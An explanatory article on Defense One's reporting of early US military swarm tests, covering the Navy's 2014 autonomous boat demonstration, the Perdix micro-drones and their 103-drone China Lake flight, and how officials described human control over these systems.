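# Defense One's Coverage of Early Military Drone Swarm Tests, Including Perdix

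## Defense One and the Navy's robot boats, 2014

A drone swarm is a group of robots that share information and divide a task among themselves, without a human steering each one. In the 2010s the US military began showing swarms to the press, starting with robot boats on a Virginia river in 2014. Next came the small Perdix surveillance drones, which fighter jets released in midair, and in 2018 aircraft meant to keep cooperating while an enemy jammed their radios. Defense One, a US news site on defense policy and technology, reported on all of them years before the Pentagon announced its Replicator drone program in August 2023.

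Atlantic Media launched Defense One in July 2013 as a digital-only offshoot of its trade publication Government Executive. The first newsroom had three people, according to GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023). A year later it had six, and the publisher's own figures, from a staff memo in Adweek's *Atlantic Media's Defense One Celebrates One-Year Anniversary Since Launch* (2014), put the site's best month at 800,000 page views and nearly 600,000 visitors. Digiday's *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One* reported that the measurement firm comScore found the traffic too low to measure, though the site was aimed more at military and security professionals than at a mass audience. GovExec's *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020) reported that the private equity firm took a controlling stake in the parent group,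 now called GovExec. Patrick Tucker, who wrote the boat story, was the site's technology editor in 2014 and is now its science and technology editor. He had previously spent nine years as deputy editor of the magazine *The Futurist*.

Defenseone.com has two 2014 accounts of the boat test, with different details, but only Tucker's is Defense One's reporting. The other ran that October in Defense Systems, a separate trade title. GovExec bought Defense Systems and several sister titles from 1105 Media in August 2021, and the old article now has a defenseone.com address. Washington Technology, one of the titles sold, covered the deal in *We're part of another GovExec media buy* (2021).

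### Swarms and human control

The Predator, the best-known military drone of the time, is flown remotely. Tucker pointed out in *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* that it takes two people, a pilot who steers and a sensor operator who works the cameras. Under that arrangement, every extra drone needs more people on the ground. Two Air Force officers, Wassmuth and Blair (2018), described the technology in *Loyal Wingman, Flocking, and Swarming* as essentially an aircraft, an autopilot and a datalink, with too little onboard computing power to make any decisions beyond the autopilot's.

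A preprogrammed formation needs no pilots, but each machine follows a path written in advance, and the program doesn't account for obstacles that drift into that path. In a swarm, each machine's software keeps recalculating its movements using data from its own sensors and its neighbors'. Smithsonian magazine's *Who Needs a Driver?* drew this contrast for the Navy's boats, each of which worked out its own route.

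Wassmuth and Blair reserve the word "swarm" for formations of roughly a hundred or more, too many for a commander to follow any single member, and call a group of about six to two dozen a flock. The Navy's 13 boats would be a flock by that count. A definition based on sharing information and dividing work has a looser requirement for group size but a stricter one for the machines' behavior.

Officials repeatedly used two phrases to describe human control of these machines. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot take a given action, such as firing, until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The phrases describe actions, so a single boat can have a sailor on the loop for steering and in the loop for shooting. Writers often didn't specify which action they meant. Anderson (2014), in *First-of-a-Kind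 Anti-swarm Technology Protects U.S. Navy Ships*, an article for the Navy magazine CHIPS, explained that the boats needed no human "in the loop", meaning nobody directing every movement by remote control. Anderson later quoted an admiral's promise that there is a human in the loop, but the admiral was referring to the decision to destroy a target, so both statements can be true.

The Pentagon's own policy used neither phrase. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set out in November 2012 and which the department has since revised, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive has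 no definition of "appropriate". Its working rules depend on who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected. The services could develop these through ordinary approval channels. On an unmanned vehicle, the design had to ensure that a weapon which lost communications would not go on to select and attack new targets by itself.
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, while an operator can stop it. The directive allowed these for defending manned bases, and for defending manned vehicles from on board, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They could not select people as targets.
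- Most other autonomous weapons needed the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before fielding. An exception covered non-lethal means such as some electronic jamming, against equipment only.

The directive does not require a human to make every decision to fire, although Smithsonian magazine said it did. For an armed escort boat, however, the practical effect was similar. The boat's gun is not aboard the manned ship it protects, so on a plain reading the exception for onboard defense would not cover it, and a boat that chose its own targets would have needed all three approvals. Having a sailor choose the targets avoided the need for those approvals.

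### The James River test

Tucker's October 2014 article begins on the James River in Virginia that August. A large ship moves downstream, surrounded by 13 small, uncrewed boats. Between them, the boats carry loudspeakers, flashing lights, a .50-caliber machine gun and a microwave weapon. A helicopter crew notices an "enemy" boat too close to the ship and relays a message. The escorts find the intruder with radar and infrared sensors, surround it without leaving a gap, and blare warnings while the ship moves to safety.

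Tucker called the exercise secret, but by then the Navy was publicizing it. Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, who headed the Office of Naval Research (ONR), and the program manager, Robert Brizzolara, briefed Pentagon reporters on 30 September, including those from ABC News, Reuters and the *Los Angeles Times*. Nearly every account of the test relies on what these two officials told the press, so agreement between outlets is weak confirmation. The chief of naval research had asked for the exercise to demonstrate how mature the technology was, according to *Autonomy and Situational Awareness for UMS*, a project page of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

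JPL developed the control system, called CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing). Klunder held up the unit for reporters, a roughly paperweight-sized cube of stacked circuits with some components that NASA had first developed for its Mars rovers. Anderson described a perception half, which takes in radar, camera and infrared data, and a decision-making half, which plans the boat's route, speed and course of action. The boats also shared their sensor data, so each had what Brizzolara called "a fused picture" of the traffic on the river. Breaking Defense's *Swarm 2* later explained that this was an achievement because software that cannot tell when two boats have detected the same vessel from different angles will count it twice. A kit cost a few thousand dollars and fitted boats the Navy already owned. Tucker reported that the algorithms were the program's biggest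 expense.

Other accounts make the test look easier than Tucker's does. *Navy Debuts Unmanned Robotic Boats with New Swarm Capability*, a Stars and Stripes report reprinted by Government Technology, says the "enemy" was a single ship that stayed still throughout. It also says the boats steered clear of dozens of other ships and obstacles, which is a real test of navigation, but it doesn't mention an opponent trying to get away.

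It is also doubtful that all 13 boats were autonomous. Tucker credited the whole group with "an unprecedented degree of autonomy". The Navy was more careful, saying in the Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014) that as many as 13 boats operated "using either autonomous or remote control". A photo caption in Defense Systems' *Navy puts autonomous 'swarmboats' into action* (2014) lists five unmanned surface vehicles and eight "high-speed maneuvering surface targets". A Navy caption in Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats* (2014) describes four of these target boats as "remotely operated". In *U.S. Navy Tests Robot Boat Swarm to Overwhelm Enemies* (2014), Hsu asked what was new, and Brizzolara spoke of five boats operating together with no humans on board.

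Most likely, five boats steered themselves and people steered some or all of the other eight remotely. De Luce (2014) reported for the news agency AFP, in *US Navy to deploy armed, robotic patrol boats*, that five boats stayed to guard the ship while eight went after the suspicious vessel. If those eight were the target boats, remote operators may have done much of the encircling.

Klunder's claim that one person could now do a job that took 40 also needs careful reading. A patrol boat of this kind normally carries three or four sailors, and 13 boats with three each makes 39, so the figure appears to cover only the escorts' crews. One sailor replaced them, watching a map with a radar overlay and stepping in only if a boat failed to respond as expected. The figure excludes the helicopter crew who found the intruder and anyone who may have been steering the target boats.

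### Who fires, and what happens when the link fails

De Luce quoted Admiral Klunder as saying that "there is always a human in the loop", both for choosing a target and for destroying it. Popular Science, Stars and Stripes and Anderson all reported versions of this promise, and according to the Navy's press release, a supervising sailor would initiate any weapons fire. In Defense One that October, Tucker reported that the boats carried a machine gun and needed "a bare minimum of guidance", but he included none of these assurances about who would decide to shoot.

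The promise was a statement of intent, since nobody fired a shot on the James River. Accounts of it also differed. Defense Systems reported that a sailor operating a boat remotely would control the weapons, which suggests that someone would take over the armed boat before it fired. In the Navy's release, the sailor supervises the whole mission and starts the firing from that role, which leaves one person with far more to watch.

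Tucker did report that a boat that loses contact goes "dead in the water", one of three fail-safes Klunder described. De Luce and Defense Systems reported the rest, which were two separate links, each with its own kill switch that let an operator halt a misbehaving boat. Stopping the boat was stricter than the directive, which only required a weapon that lost contact not to pick new targets. In a real strait, however, an enemy could stop a ship's escorts by jamming their radios. De Luce presented these measures as precautions for the demonstration, so a version for the fleet might have behaved differently.

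### The critics

Tucker contrasted the Navy's enthusiasm with the views of three outside experts. Noel Sharkey, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Sheffield, thought armed drones were already spreading too fast and saw autonomy as the last limit not yet crossed: "Don't make them fully autonomous." He said this to Defense One in May, before the test, so his warning was general. Matthew Bolton, a political scientist at Pace University, argued that telling a fighter from a civilian takes a soldier's judgment, and that "death by algorithm" violates a person's right to life, dignity and due process. As a precedent, he cited anti-personnel landmines, which most countries outlawed because they kill without direct human control.

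Both objections concern machines that choose whom to attack. On the James River, a helicopter crew picked out the suspicious boat, and by Klunder's account a sailor would have decided whether to fire. Sharkey and Bolton were arguing about where the technology was heading, but Tucker left out the firing rule, which makes their criticism seem to apply to the boats more than it did. The criticism applied better to a 2016 test in which, Breaking Defense reported, the software itself classified vessels as friend or enemy, with a human supervisor who could overrule it.

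Steven Omohundro, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, took a milder view, arguing that competition pushes militaries toward faster and less predictable systems but that careful design can limit the danger. He was particularly worried that hackers or enemies could seize control of such weapons. Requiring a human to approve each shot offers little protection against this, because whoever takes over the sailor's console can also approve shots.

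### Was it like a prefrontal cortex?

In the article's boldest sentence, Tucker wrote that the boats showed behaviors "we associate with the presence of a humanistic pre-frontal cortex", the region at the front of the brain that supports planning and weighing choices. According to the article, the boats could plan actions as circumstances changed and compare the costs and benefits of different routes, all "in perfect collaboration". Klunder encouraged such comparisons, telling reporters that the software was "far more developed than just bees".

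Each boat did compute its own path through traffic and adjust it as other vessels moved, but the part about collaboration is inaccurate. According to Breaking Defense, the boats agreed on what they were seeing, and then each one separately chose between two behaviors, escort and attack. The comparison to bees was still fairly apt, because the boats all ran the same program and tended to react in the same way, like small children at soccer who all chase the ball and leave the goal empty.

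Tucker's article quoted an academic paper on robot boats that guard a ship among civilian traffic, to suggest how the Navy's undisclosed methods might work. The paper's list of problems to solve ended with "multi-agent task allocation and planning". Task allocation is how a swarm decides which member does which part of a mission. The Navy's boats could not yet do this together in 2014. *Autonomous Swarmboats* (Smalley, 2016) lists it among the abilities that ONR added after that year. So the James River boats met the first half of the definition of a swarm, sharing information, much better than the second.

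In October 2016, ONR demonstrated boats that could divide tasks among themselves, using four to guard a stretch of the lower Chesapeake Bay. When an intruder appeared, the group assigned one boat to shadow it while the other three kept patrolling. When a second intruder came, another boat left the patrol and two remained. Brizzolara said that with the 2014 software, all four might have gone after the first intruder.

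This was still a demonstration, but Klunder had said in 2014 that the system would be fully operational the following year, and Tucker reported the forecast without comment. Peter Singer, a technology expert at the New America Foundation, told Stars and Stripes that he expected the trouble to come from Navy factions attached to crewed ships, and doubted that engineering would be the obstacle. He also wondered whether the boats would survive the "valley of death," when the Navy decided which programs to pay for.

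## The Perdix drones, from first air drop to the 103-drone test

In February 2016, Defense Secretary Ash Carter previewed the next defense budget at the Economic Club of Washington and highlighted an office that the Pentagon seldom discussed. The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) finds new uses for existing military and commercial technology. Carter had created it in 2012, when he was deputy secretary, and had appointed William Roper to run it. Roper was a physicist who had worked at Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's defense research center. According to the Department of Defense's *Remarks Previewing the FY 2017 Defense Budget*, the SCO's projects included the Navy's self-driving boats, an "arsenal plane" that would carry extra weapons for newer jets, and swarming micro-drones. A fighter had released some of these drones at Mach 0.9, nine-tenths of the speed of sound, during an exercise in Alaska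 in 2015.

Defense Systems' *DOD office looks to field weapons faster* found it unclear how the SCO differed from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, beyond a stronger push to get weapons into the field. Roper explained the difference more fully in *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), a transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS. He said the SCO had to work on things much closer to delivery than DARPA's projects. He said it also wanted machines the military could accept losing, because rivals would be able to match its expensive ones.

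Some people in the Pentagon wondered whether Carter's speech had revealed classified information. In a *Washington Post* article reprinted in UAS Vision's *Pentagon Office Plans Drone Swarms*, Roper said Carter had sought clearance first, as part of an effort to get the attention of potential adversaries. Carter was also asking for $902 million for the SCO in 2017, 18 times what it had started with. The office therefore had two good reasons to publicize its successes, and almost everything the public knows about its drones comes from the SCO, its partners or Roper.

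### From a student project to Alaska

The Perdix drone weighs 290 grams and has a wingspan of just under a foot. MIT aeronautics students built the first one in 2010, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*. Lincoln Laboratory took over development in 2013, after the folding-wing aircraft withstood a launch load of 300 times the force of gravity. The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* traces the name to Perdix, a student in Greek myth whom Athena turned into a bird as he fell from a tower.

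The drone is so small because it has to fit in a fighter's flare dispenser, which normally ejects flares to decoy heat-seeking missiles. *Development of an In-Flight-Deployable Micro-UAV* (Tao and Hansman, 2016) describes an MIT drone that appears to be an ancestor or close relative of Perdix. It measured 49 by 62 by 180 millimeters when packed for launch, weighed 220 grams, and was designed for release from a jet at Mach 0.8, between 25,000 and 35,000 feet. Its designers estimated that it could fly level for 45 minutes at 30,000 feet with a 10-gram payload. For the heavier Perdix, the SCO promised only "more than 20 minutes" and gave no altitude.

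The Air Force Test Pilot School made the first air drop of Perdix drones in September 2014, according to the SCO's fact sheet, releasing them from F-16 flare canisters at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD's Pathfinder to Progressive Projects* puts the school's first test in 2015. The earlier date fits better with the Naval Air Systems Command's *'60 Minutes' showcases work at China Lake*, which reports that Lincoln Laboratory tested Perdix at the Navy's China Lake range from 2014 onward.

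In 2015 the SCO took the drones to Northern Edge, a military exercise in Alaska, for 90 surveillance missions over land and sea. One of its first swarms, with 20 drones, flew there. The fact sheet doesn't specify whether a "mission" is one drone's flight or a whole group's, which greatly affects the total number of flights. Its September date is also doubtful, because the *Post* story that SOFREP reprinted as *Veil of secrecy lifted on Pentagon office planning 'Avatar' fighters* placed the experiment in the summer, and Motherboard dated a Perdix test video to June.

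### Defense One's article of September 2016

Defense One covered Perdix a month before its biggest test, in *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet's Flare Dispensers*. Roper had briefed reporters that Thursday, and a photograph shows him holding a fourth-generation drone next to its canister. The article compared Perdix, about the size of a soda bottle, with the meter-long Coyote drones in the Navy's LOCUST swarm program. It also stressed that Perdix was for surveillance and that the SCO assembled it entirely from commercial parts in a 3D-printed fuselage.

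Roper said nobody sold a hobby drone that could go into a flare dispenser and work at minus 40. But "every single piece of Perdix has a part number", he said, so anyone could order the pieces and build one. The Pentagon could have designed a better version of each component, but he expected the smartphone industry to keep improving the commercial ones. The SCO could then put the newer parts into the next version. In Alaska, his team had changed the software after a flight and flown again the next day.

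The SCO had flown Perdix more than 500 times, about 300 of them from aircraft, but Roper still had no reliability rating for it. He said it would take many more air drops to give the Air Force "a reliability rating of pick-a-number", and that a drone with a low rating would be a poor match for a critical mission such as finding a target quickly. The SCO also had to determine how long the drones could loiter and how fast they flew. It planned to decide by the end of the next fiscal year, in September 2017, whether Perdix was ready to move to the Air Force.

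The SCO brought out a new generation of Perdix roughly every six or seven months, Roper told Air Force Magazine. He praised the quick redesigns, but they made it harder to produce the reliability estimate the Air Force would want, because much of the test record came from designs the SCO no longer flew. Three hundred drops of a single design would normally be enough to estimate its reliability to within a few percentage points.

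The article quotes only Roper, whereas Tucker's boat story quoted three outside experts. It also attributes Gremlins, a program for launching and recovering drones in midair, to the Air Force, though DARPA ran it. But it does report that the SCO had yet to prove the drone dependable, which much of the later coverage omitted.

### 103 drones at China Lake

In October 2016, three F/A-18 Super Hornets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake. Roper had struggled to find a range that would host the test. In Air Force Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019), he recalled that officials asked him for each drone's flight plan. He didn't have any, because the drones would work out their own routes, so he offered to draw a box that they would stay inside.

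A crew from the CBS program *60 Minutes* filmed the test. Roper says in 60 Minutes' *Military Drones* that his first reaction to the request to film was that it "sounds like a horrible idea", since he didn't want to fail on camera. He agreed partly because the SCO wanted the world to see its work. The drones were so fast and erratic that CBS hired a cameraman who normally followed golf balls, according to CBS News' *Capturing the swarm*.

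According to the broadcast, the swarm was more than three times larger than any Roper's team had flown before. A Navy test engineer told NAVAIR that it was also more than three times larger than any other known swarm launched from the air or the ground. The Department of Defense's press release more cautiously described it as "one of the world's largest micro-drone swarms".

The released video shows four tasks. International Business Times' *Military Drones* describes three attempts at hovering over targets, then a flight in a circle 100 meters wide, with several drones crashing along the way. Popular Science's *The Pentagon's new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* notes that a human had set the points the swarm flew to, and that the drones' own decisions seem limited to where they flew. This is narrower than the "collective decision-making" in the press release. Still,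 the final maneuver showed how easily the SCO could change the software. Roper told Air Force Magazine that his team thought of it after arriving at the lake and programmed it within hours.

The Pentagon announced the results on 9 January 2017, the day after the broadcast. Defense One's own staff do not appear to have covered the announcement. The article now on defenseone.com, *DoD ramps micro-drones after successful 'swarm' test*, came from Defense Systems and closely follows the press release and fact sheet. All three misname the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's link to technology companies, as the "Defense Industrial Unit-Experimental". The article's only quotes, from Roper and Carter, come from the release, so it does not independently support the official account. It also gives 60 knots as the drones' top speed, though the fact sheet lists their airspeed as more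 than 40 to 60 knots.

### A flight, step by step

No single account follows a Perdix from the jet to the ground, but several of them together give this sequence:

1. The flare dispenser fires out the folded drone in a carbon fiber canister. The canister shields it from a wind of several hundred meters per second, Defense One reported.
2. The canister slows down and opens. In the design that Tao and Hansman described, a trailing streamer steadies the case and slows it to about 40 meters per second before the wings unfold. The *Post* wrote of parachutes in Alaska, so the SCO may have changed the method.
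3. The drone's computer starts up during the fall and works out the drone's orientation. Commercial parts vary slightly, so the software also corrects for small differences in weight between one drone and the next.
4. Once it is flying steadily, the drone makes radio contact with the others. Each drone transmits its position and what it is doing, "many, many times a second" while the group is first sorting itself out, Roper told 60 Minutes.
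5. The drones take up a mission that the operator has given to the whole group, such as surveying a field, which officials called a "play". Roper did not say whether the mission is already in the drones' memory at launch or arrives by radio.
6. The drones' software then handles task allocation. In one test that CBS filmed, eight drones had the job of flying down a road as a team and split it up among themselves.
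7. If drones drop out, the others divide the work again.
8. When the battery runs low, the drone attempts a soft landing. The SCO treats Perdix as expendable, so nobody has to retrieve it.

Roper told Air Force Magazine that, to test the seventh step at China Lake, his SCO team pulled drones out of the group to see whether the others would detect their absence and relay that information. The team also checked whether the swarm could recognize a returning drone and assign it work again. Any drone that failed to respond within 60 seconds received a kill signal.

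### How a swarm without a leader divides its work

Roper's best-known description of Perdix, in the press release, was that the drones are "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain". In a system of this type, each drone runs the same software on its own computer and keeps its own copy of shared information, such as every drone's position and task. The drones use radio messages to keep these copies in agreement. "No leader" means that no single drone assigns tasks, so an enemy cannot stop the swarm by shooting down a particular member.

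The same setup allows self-healing, the swarm's ability to rearrange itself when drones are lost or added. Because each drone transmits many times a second, the others can detect after a short silence that one is missing and reassign its task. If the missing drone only has a broken radio, two drones end up doing the same job, which wastes effort but leaves no task uncovered.

All of this depends on the radios. Roper said that every Perdix communicates with every other one. If all 103 drones linked directly, there would be 5,253 pairs (103 × 102 ÷ 2, to count each pair once). The 20-drone swarm in Alaska would have had 190, so a roughly fivefold increase in drones would produce nearly 28 times as many pairs.

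Broadcasting makes this easier because one transmission can reach all the other drones at once, but if each of the 103 drones sent ten updates a second, the swarm would still have to fit 1,030 messages a second into its share of the airwaves. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who led Duke University's robotics program, told Smithsonian magazine that a swarm's size has no theoretical limit but is limited in practice by bandwidth. Drones can also relay messages through their neighbors, which requires fewer direct links but takes longer. The SCO did not say which arrangement Perdix used.

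Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, published one way for vehicles to divide tasks without a leader. Their method alternates between two phases:

- Each vehicle's software scores the available tasks, for example by how little extra flying they would take, and bids on those that suit it best.
- Neighboring vehicles exchange lists of the highest bid they know of for each task and the vehicle that made it. A vehicle that sees a higher bid than its own gives up the task and bids on something else.

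When the lists stop changing, each task that drew a bid has exactly one winner, and there was no need for an auctioneer.

As a second example, imagine 100 drones surveying a field in a 10-by-10 grid, with one drone per cell. Ten drones fail, so the other 90 must cover the ten empty cells. Three drones bid on one of these cells. The drone just west of it has plenty of battery left and bids 8, the drone to the east has less and bids 6, and a drone two cells away bids 5. At first, each drone lists itself as the winner. After they exchange lists, all three lists show the western drone with a bid of 8, and the other two drones bid on other empty cells. If no drone takes on more than one extra cell, ten drones end up with two cells each and 80 keep only their original one.

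The simplest version of the method would not work here because it allows each vehicle only one task, and all 90 drones already have a cell. Choi and colleagues' second version lets a vehicle collect several tasks in order. If another vehicle outbids it for one of them, it drops that task and every task it added afterward, because it scored the later tasks assuming it would do the earlier one first. If the scoring meets certain conditions and the vehicles have consistent information, the result is always at least half as good as the best possible assignment. Finding the best assignment can take too long in flight. Roper described a similar compromise to 60 Minutes, saying that the drones should "converge to a good enough solution" and then proceed.

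Real radio messages also arrive late or at different times. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extends the method to vehicles that do not synchronize their messages. But no allocation method can replace the battery power the swarm has lost. A drone that takes on a second cell has roughly twice the ground to cover, and a Perdix might run out of power before it finishes because its flight time is short.

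Neither the SCO nor Lincoln Laboratory appears to have published the algorithm that Perdix used. The laboratory devoted a 2017 issue of its journal to autonomous systems, but *A Letter from the Director* (Evans, 2017) only mentions drone swarms that can "self-assemble and adapt". The auction method and Perdix both have roots at MIT, so a connection is plausible but not established.

### Conflicting and missing figures

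Published figures for Perdix often disagree, mostly because they describe different versions or different tests.

| | Official figures, January 2017 | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Sixth | Defense One, September 2016: seventh |
| Launch speed | Mach 0.6 | Carter, on Alaska: Mach 0.9; 60 Minutes: almost the speed of sound |
| Lowest temperature | −10 °C (14 °F) | Defense One: −40; Air Force Magazine: −20 or −30 °F |
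| Fuselage | Injection-molded | Defense One: 3D-printed |
| Total flown | More than 670 | Defense One, September 2016: more than 500 |

The sixth generation flew at China Lake. Roper expected to finish designing the seventh in the summer of 2017, so Defense One was probably counting an unfinished design when it wrote that the SCO was "now on" its seventh. Switching from 3D-printed to molded fuselages makes sense for an office that wanted companies to build 1,000 drones in a year, since molding is usually faster for large batches.

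The best speed figure for the October test is the official one, Mach 0.6, or about 195 meters per second in air at −10 °C. Carter's Mach 0.9 refers to Alaska, so both could be right. Roper gave −40°, which is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, as an example of what the drone had to withstand, while the Pentagon said the October test had confirmed the design's reliability at −10 °C. The January figures don't show that Perdix worked at −40°.

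The SCO released no failure rate with those results. Months later, Air Force Magazine reported that "upwards of 90 percent" of the drones had survived deployment, a big improvement on early versions, many of which had failed to communicate or been destroyed by the cold. It is unclear how this fits the official count. If the jets released 103 drones, as the Pentagon said, as many as ten may have failed before joining the swarm. But in the broadcast, someone on the range calls out "104 alive". If the official count was of survivors, the jets could have released up to about 115. The percentage also excludes drones that crashed after deployment.

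For the self-healing test, the SCO did not say how many drones it removed, how long the others took to adjust or whether they ever failed to. It published no sensor results either. 60 Minutes suggested that Perdix drones with cell phone cameras could hunt for people fleeing along several roads, but the four tasks in the released video tested only where the drones flew. Eight months after the flight, Roper said his team was "very pleased" with the software and was still going through the data.

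## How officials described human control of Perdix

The Strategic Capabilities Office said in a January 2017 fact sheet that steering 100 drones one by one would overwhelm anyone. Perdix operators instead call "plays", such as surveilling a field, as a sports coach would, and the drones decide how best to run them. Because the drones cannot change the play, the office reasoned, operators "can predict the swarm's behavior without having to micromanage it". Cummings, the Duke roboticist, told the magazine Air & Space/Smithsonian that a playbook lets a person tell a team of robots what to do without typing lines of code.

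Roper had told reporters much the same thing in September 2016. Defense One reported him as saying that the drones have a mission as a group and work out the best way to do it, and that "all the user has to talk to is the swarm".

On 28 March 2017, at an event of the Air Force Association's Mitchell Institute in Arlington, Virginia, he seemed to contradict the fact sheet. Defense One's article on the talk, which Government Executive also ran as *The Next Big War Will Turn on AI, Says U.S. Secret-Weapons Czar*, quoted him as saying of Perdix, "You have no idea where the [drones] are going to go." He called this "awesome" because the pilot doesn't have to steer each one with a joystick. But an operator who can predict a swarm's behavior should have some idea where it is going.

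### Mission, assignment and path

The two statements are compatible if they refer to different decisions. Someone or something has to settle which mission the swarm flies, which drone does which part of it, and what path each drone takes. For the eight drones that CBS filmed flying down a road, the decisions divide like this:

| Decision | Who or what makes it | What the operator can predict |
|---|---|---|
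| Mission | The operator, by calling a play | The group will try to cover the road |
| Assignment | The swarm's software | Some drone should take each stretch, but not which one |
| Path | The swarm's software | Roughly where the group will be, but not any one drone's route |

If the road has eight stretches and each drone takes one, there are 40,320 possible assignments (8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1). Any of them would carry out the play, so the operator has little reason to care which one the drones choose. The fact sheet's claim and Roper's remark are therefore both correct, the first about the mission and the second about the drones' paths.

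In *Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli similarly separate command (the orders people give) from control (how the swarm distributes tasks) and coordination (how the robots carry out those tasks together). Only command is a relationship between people and machines. They also found no general method for explaining how rules for individual robots produce the group's behavior, so operators have to rely heavily on having watched a play many times to predict how it will look in the air.

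Some of this unpredictability comes from the leaderless design that Roper praised. Scharre (2015) argued in *Commanding the Swarm* that the specific actions of a fully decentralized swarm may not be predictable. The Pentagon's release compared Perdix to swarms in nature. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* argues that a robot swarm modeled on a natural one inherits its risks along with its strengths.

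A fixed play also doesn't guarantee that enough drones will survive to finish the job, or that the software will run the play correctly. It doesn't necessarily keep the drones inside a particular area either. At China Lake, the box that Roper offered to draw was meant to do that.

A play may reflect the intentions of the commander who uses it or of the people who designed it. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) compared two American missile systems. Operators of the Army's Patriot choose from several preprogrammed modes on a display. On the Navy's Aegis, commanders write a doctrine for each new mission that limits how the crew can use the system, and someone has to insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Some analysts therefore argue that Aegis reflects the commander's intent, while Patriot reflects that of its designers and testers.

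A Perdix play looks more like a mode on the Patriot missile system. This hardly mattered at China Lake, where the designers were present and could program a new maneuver in hours. A squadron with a set of plays and no programmers would depend much more on what the designers had foreseen.

Verbruggen later described a mistake that a playbook failed to prevent, in an article that Beyond the Horizon also published as *Drone swarms*. In a December 2020 test for the US military's Golden Horde program, the mission failed because two weapons carrying a programmed playbook bombed the wrong target.

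Roper told Air Force Magazine that the seventh generation of Perdix might include software that teaches itself, but he wouldn't specify what he wanted it to learn. If it learned new ways to carry out commands, operators would be less able to predict its behavior from earlier tests.

### Coach or quarterback?

Roper often used American football to explain human control of drones. Two weeks before the March talk, he told a panel that commanding drones would be a lot like calling a play in the video game *Madden*. *Pokemon Go, Call of Duty and the future of warfare* (Jankowski, 2017) reported that the human would direct the mission and the drones would make small decisions. In Arlington he called the human operator a "quarterback".

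A coach sends in a play from the sideline, but a quarterback on the field can see how the defense has lined up and change the play before it starts. Blair and Hughes extended the comparison in *Lombardi's War*, calling for officers who can see the entire field and, like the quarterback Peyton Manning, have "free rein to change plays". They also warned that commanders who keep taking manual control of their robots will lose track of the larger fight.

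The SCO's team at China Lake could at least see the field. 60 Minutes showed the group of eight moving on a computer screen but did not explain whether the positions came from the drones' own radio signals, which a pilot might also be able to receive, or from the range's tracking equipment.

There is less evidence that anyone could change the play. Roper told Air Force Magazine that his team was "doing a lot of active things to the UAVs while they're flying", such as taking drones out of the group and putting them back, so people could intervene with individual drones. While the eight flew, he said in CBS News' *Preview*, "We've given them a mission at this point", which suggests that the team was sending plays during the flight, though it could have loaded them beforehand. According to the fact sheet, the drones cannot change a play, but the sheet doesn't cover whether an operator can.

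Warrior Maven's *Air Force F-16 Launches Attack Drones* reported that the Pentagon had not yet managed to build mini-drones that could return to the aircraft that launched them. The team could not call the drones back to the jets, but it could end a flight. On the broadcast, someone announced "all units down, all units killed", and any drone that failed to respond within 60 seconds got a kill signal.

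At 40 to 60 knots, a drone covers between 1.2 and 1.9 kilometers in 60 seconds. CBS gave the swarm's patrol area as three square miles. If the area was square, each side was about 2.8 kilometers, so a silent drone could have flown up to two-thirds of the way across before the signal went out. A drone that could no longer receive the signal would have kept flying until it crashed or its battery ran out.

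In the test, people were "on the loop," meaning they were watching and able to step in. No published account establishes that a user in the field would have had the same screen and controls. Roper told Air Force Magazine that Perdix was something you could hand to a marine to throw out of the back of a moving airplane, but he did not describe what the marine would do after that.

The Pentagon's January release contained a stronger promise. It said Roper stressed that humans "will always be in the loop" in the battle network of the future. If that means approving each action, it doesn't describe Perdix, which divided up tasks and chose routes without human approval. It does fit the choice of play, which people made. Popular Science reported Roper's assurance but ended by questioning "how much human control, exactly, is in the process".

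The quarterback may not have been a Perdix operator. Air Force Magazine's (2017) report on the Arlington talk linked the word to a sort of command hub that flies forward with a person aboard. That sounds more like Avatar, another SCO program, in which one crewed jet would command several uncrewed aircraft. Defense One placed the quarterback remark shortly after the Perdix quote, which makes the two seem related.

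Interviewed by Roght (2017) in *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre said that a person who instructs each vehicle separately can handle only a single-digit number of them, while a person who instructs the swarm as a whole faces basically no limit. A quarterback, who can give each of ten teammates a separate job, is close to the first case. Perdix belongs to the second because its 103 drones all followed one play.

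### The March talk in other outlets

Defense One's article was mostly about data. Roper predicted that on the first day or two of a war, aircraft would collect information and leave enemy planes alone, so that the American learning system would become smarter than the opponent's. The article briefly mentioned Perdix as an example of machines that can "improvise (a bit)" while answering to a human operator. It also reported that the Pentagon did not want to replace human decision-making.

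Three other outlets reported the talk, but none included the line about having no idea where the drones would go. Breaking Defense's *Forget The Terminator; Suicide & Data Drones Are Future, Says SCO's Roper* (2017) opened with a remark that Defense One left out. Roper complained that every story about military autonomy came with a picture of the Terminator, and said that this kind of autonomy was "a future I just can't see". The remark was only a forecast, so it gave readers little information about any actual safeguard.

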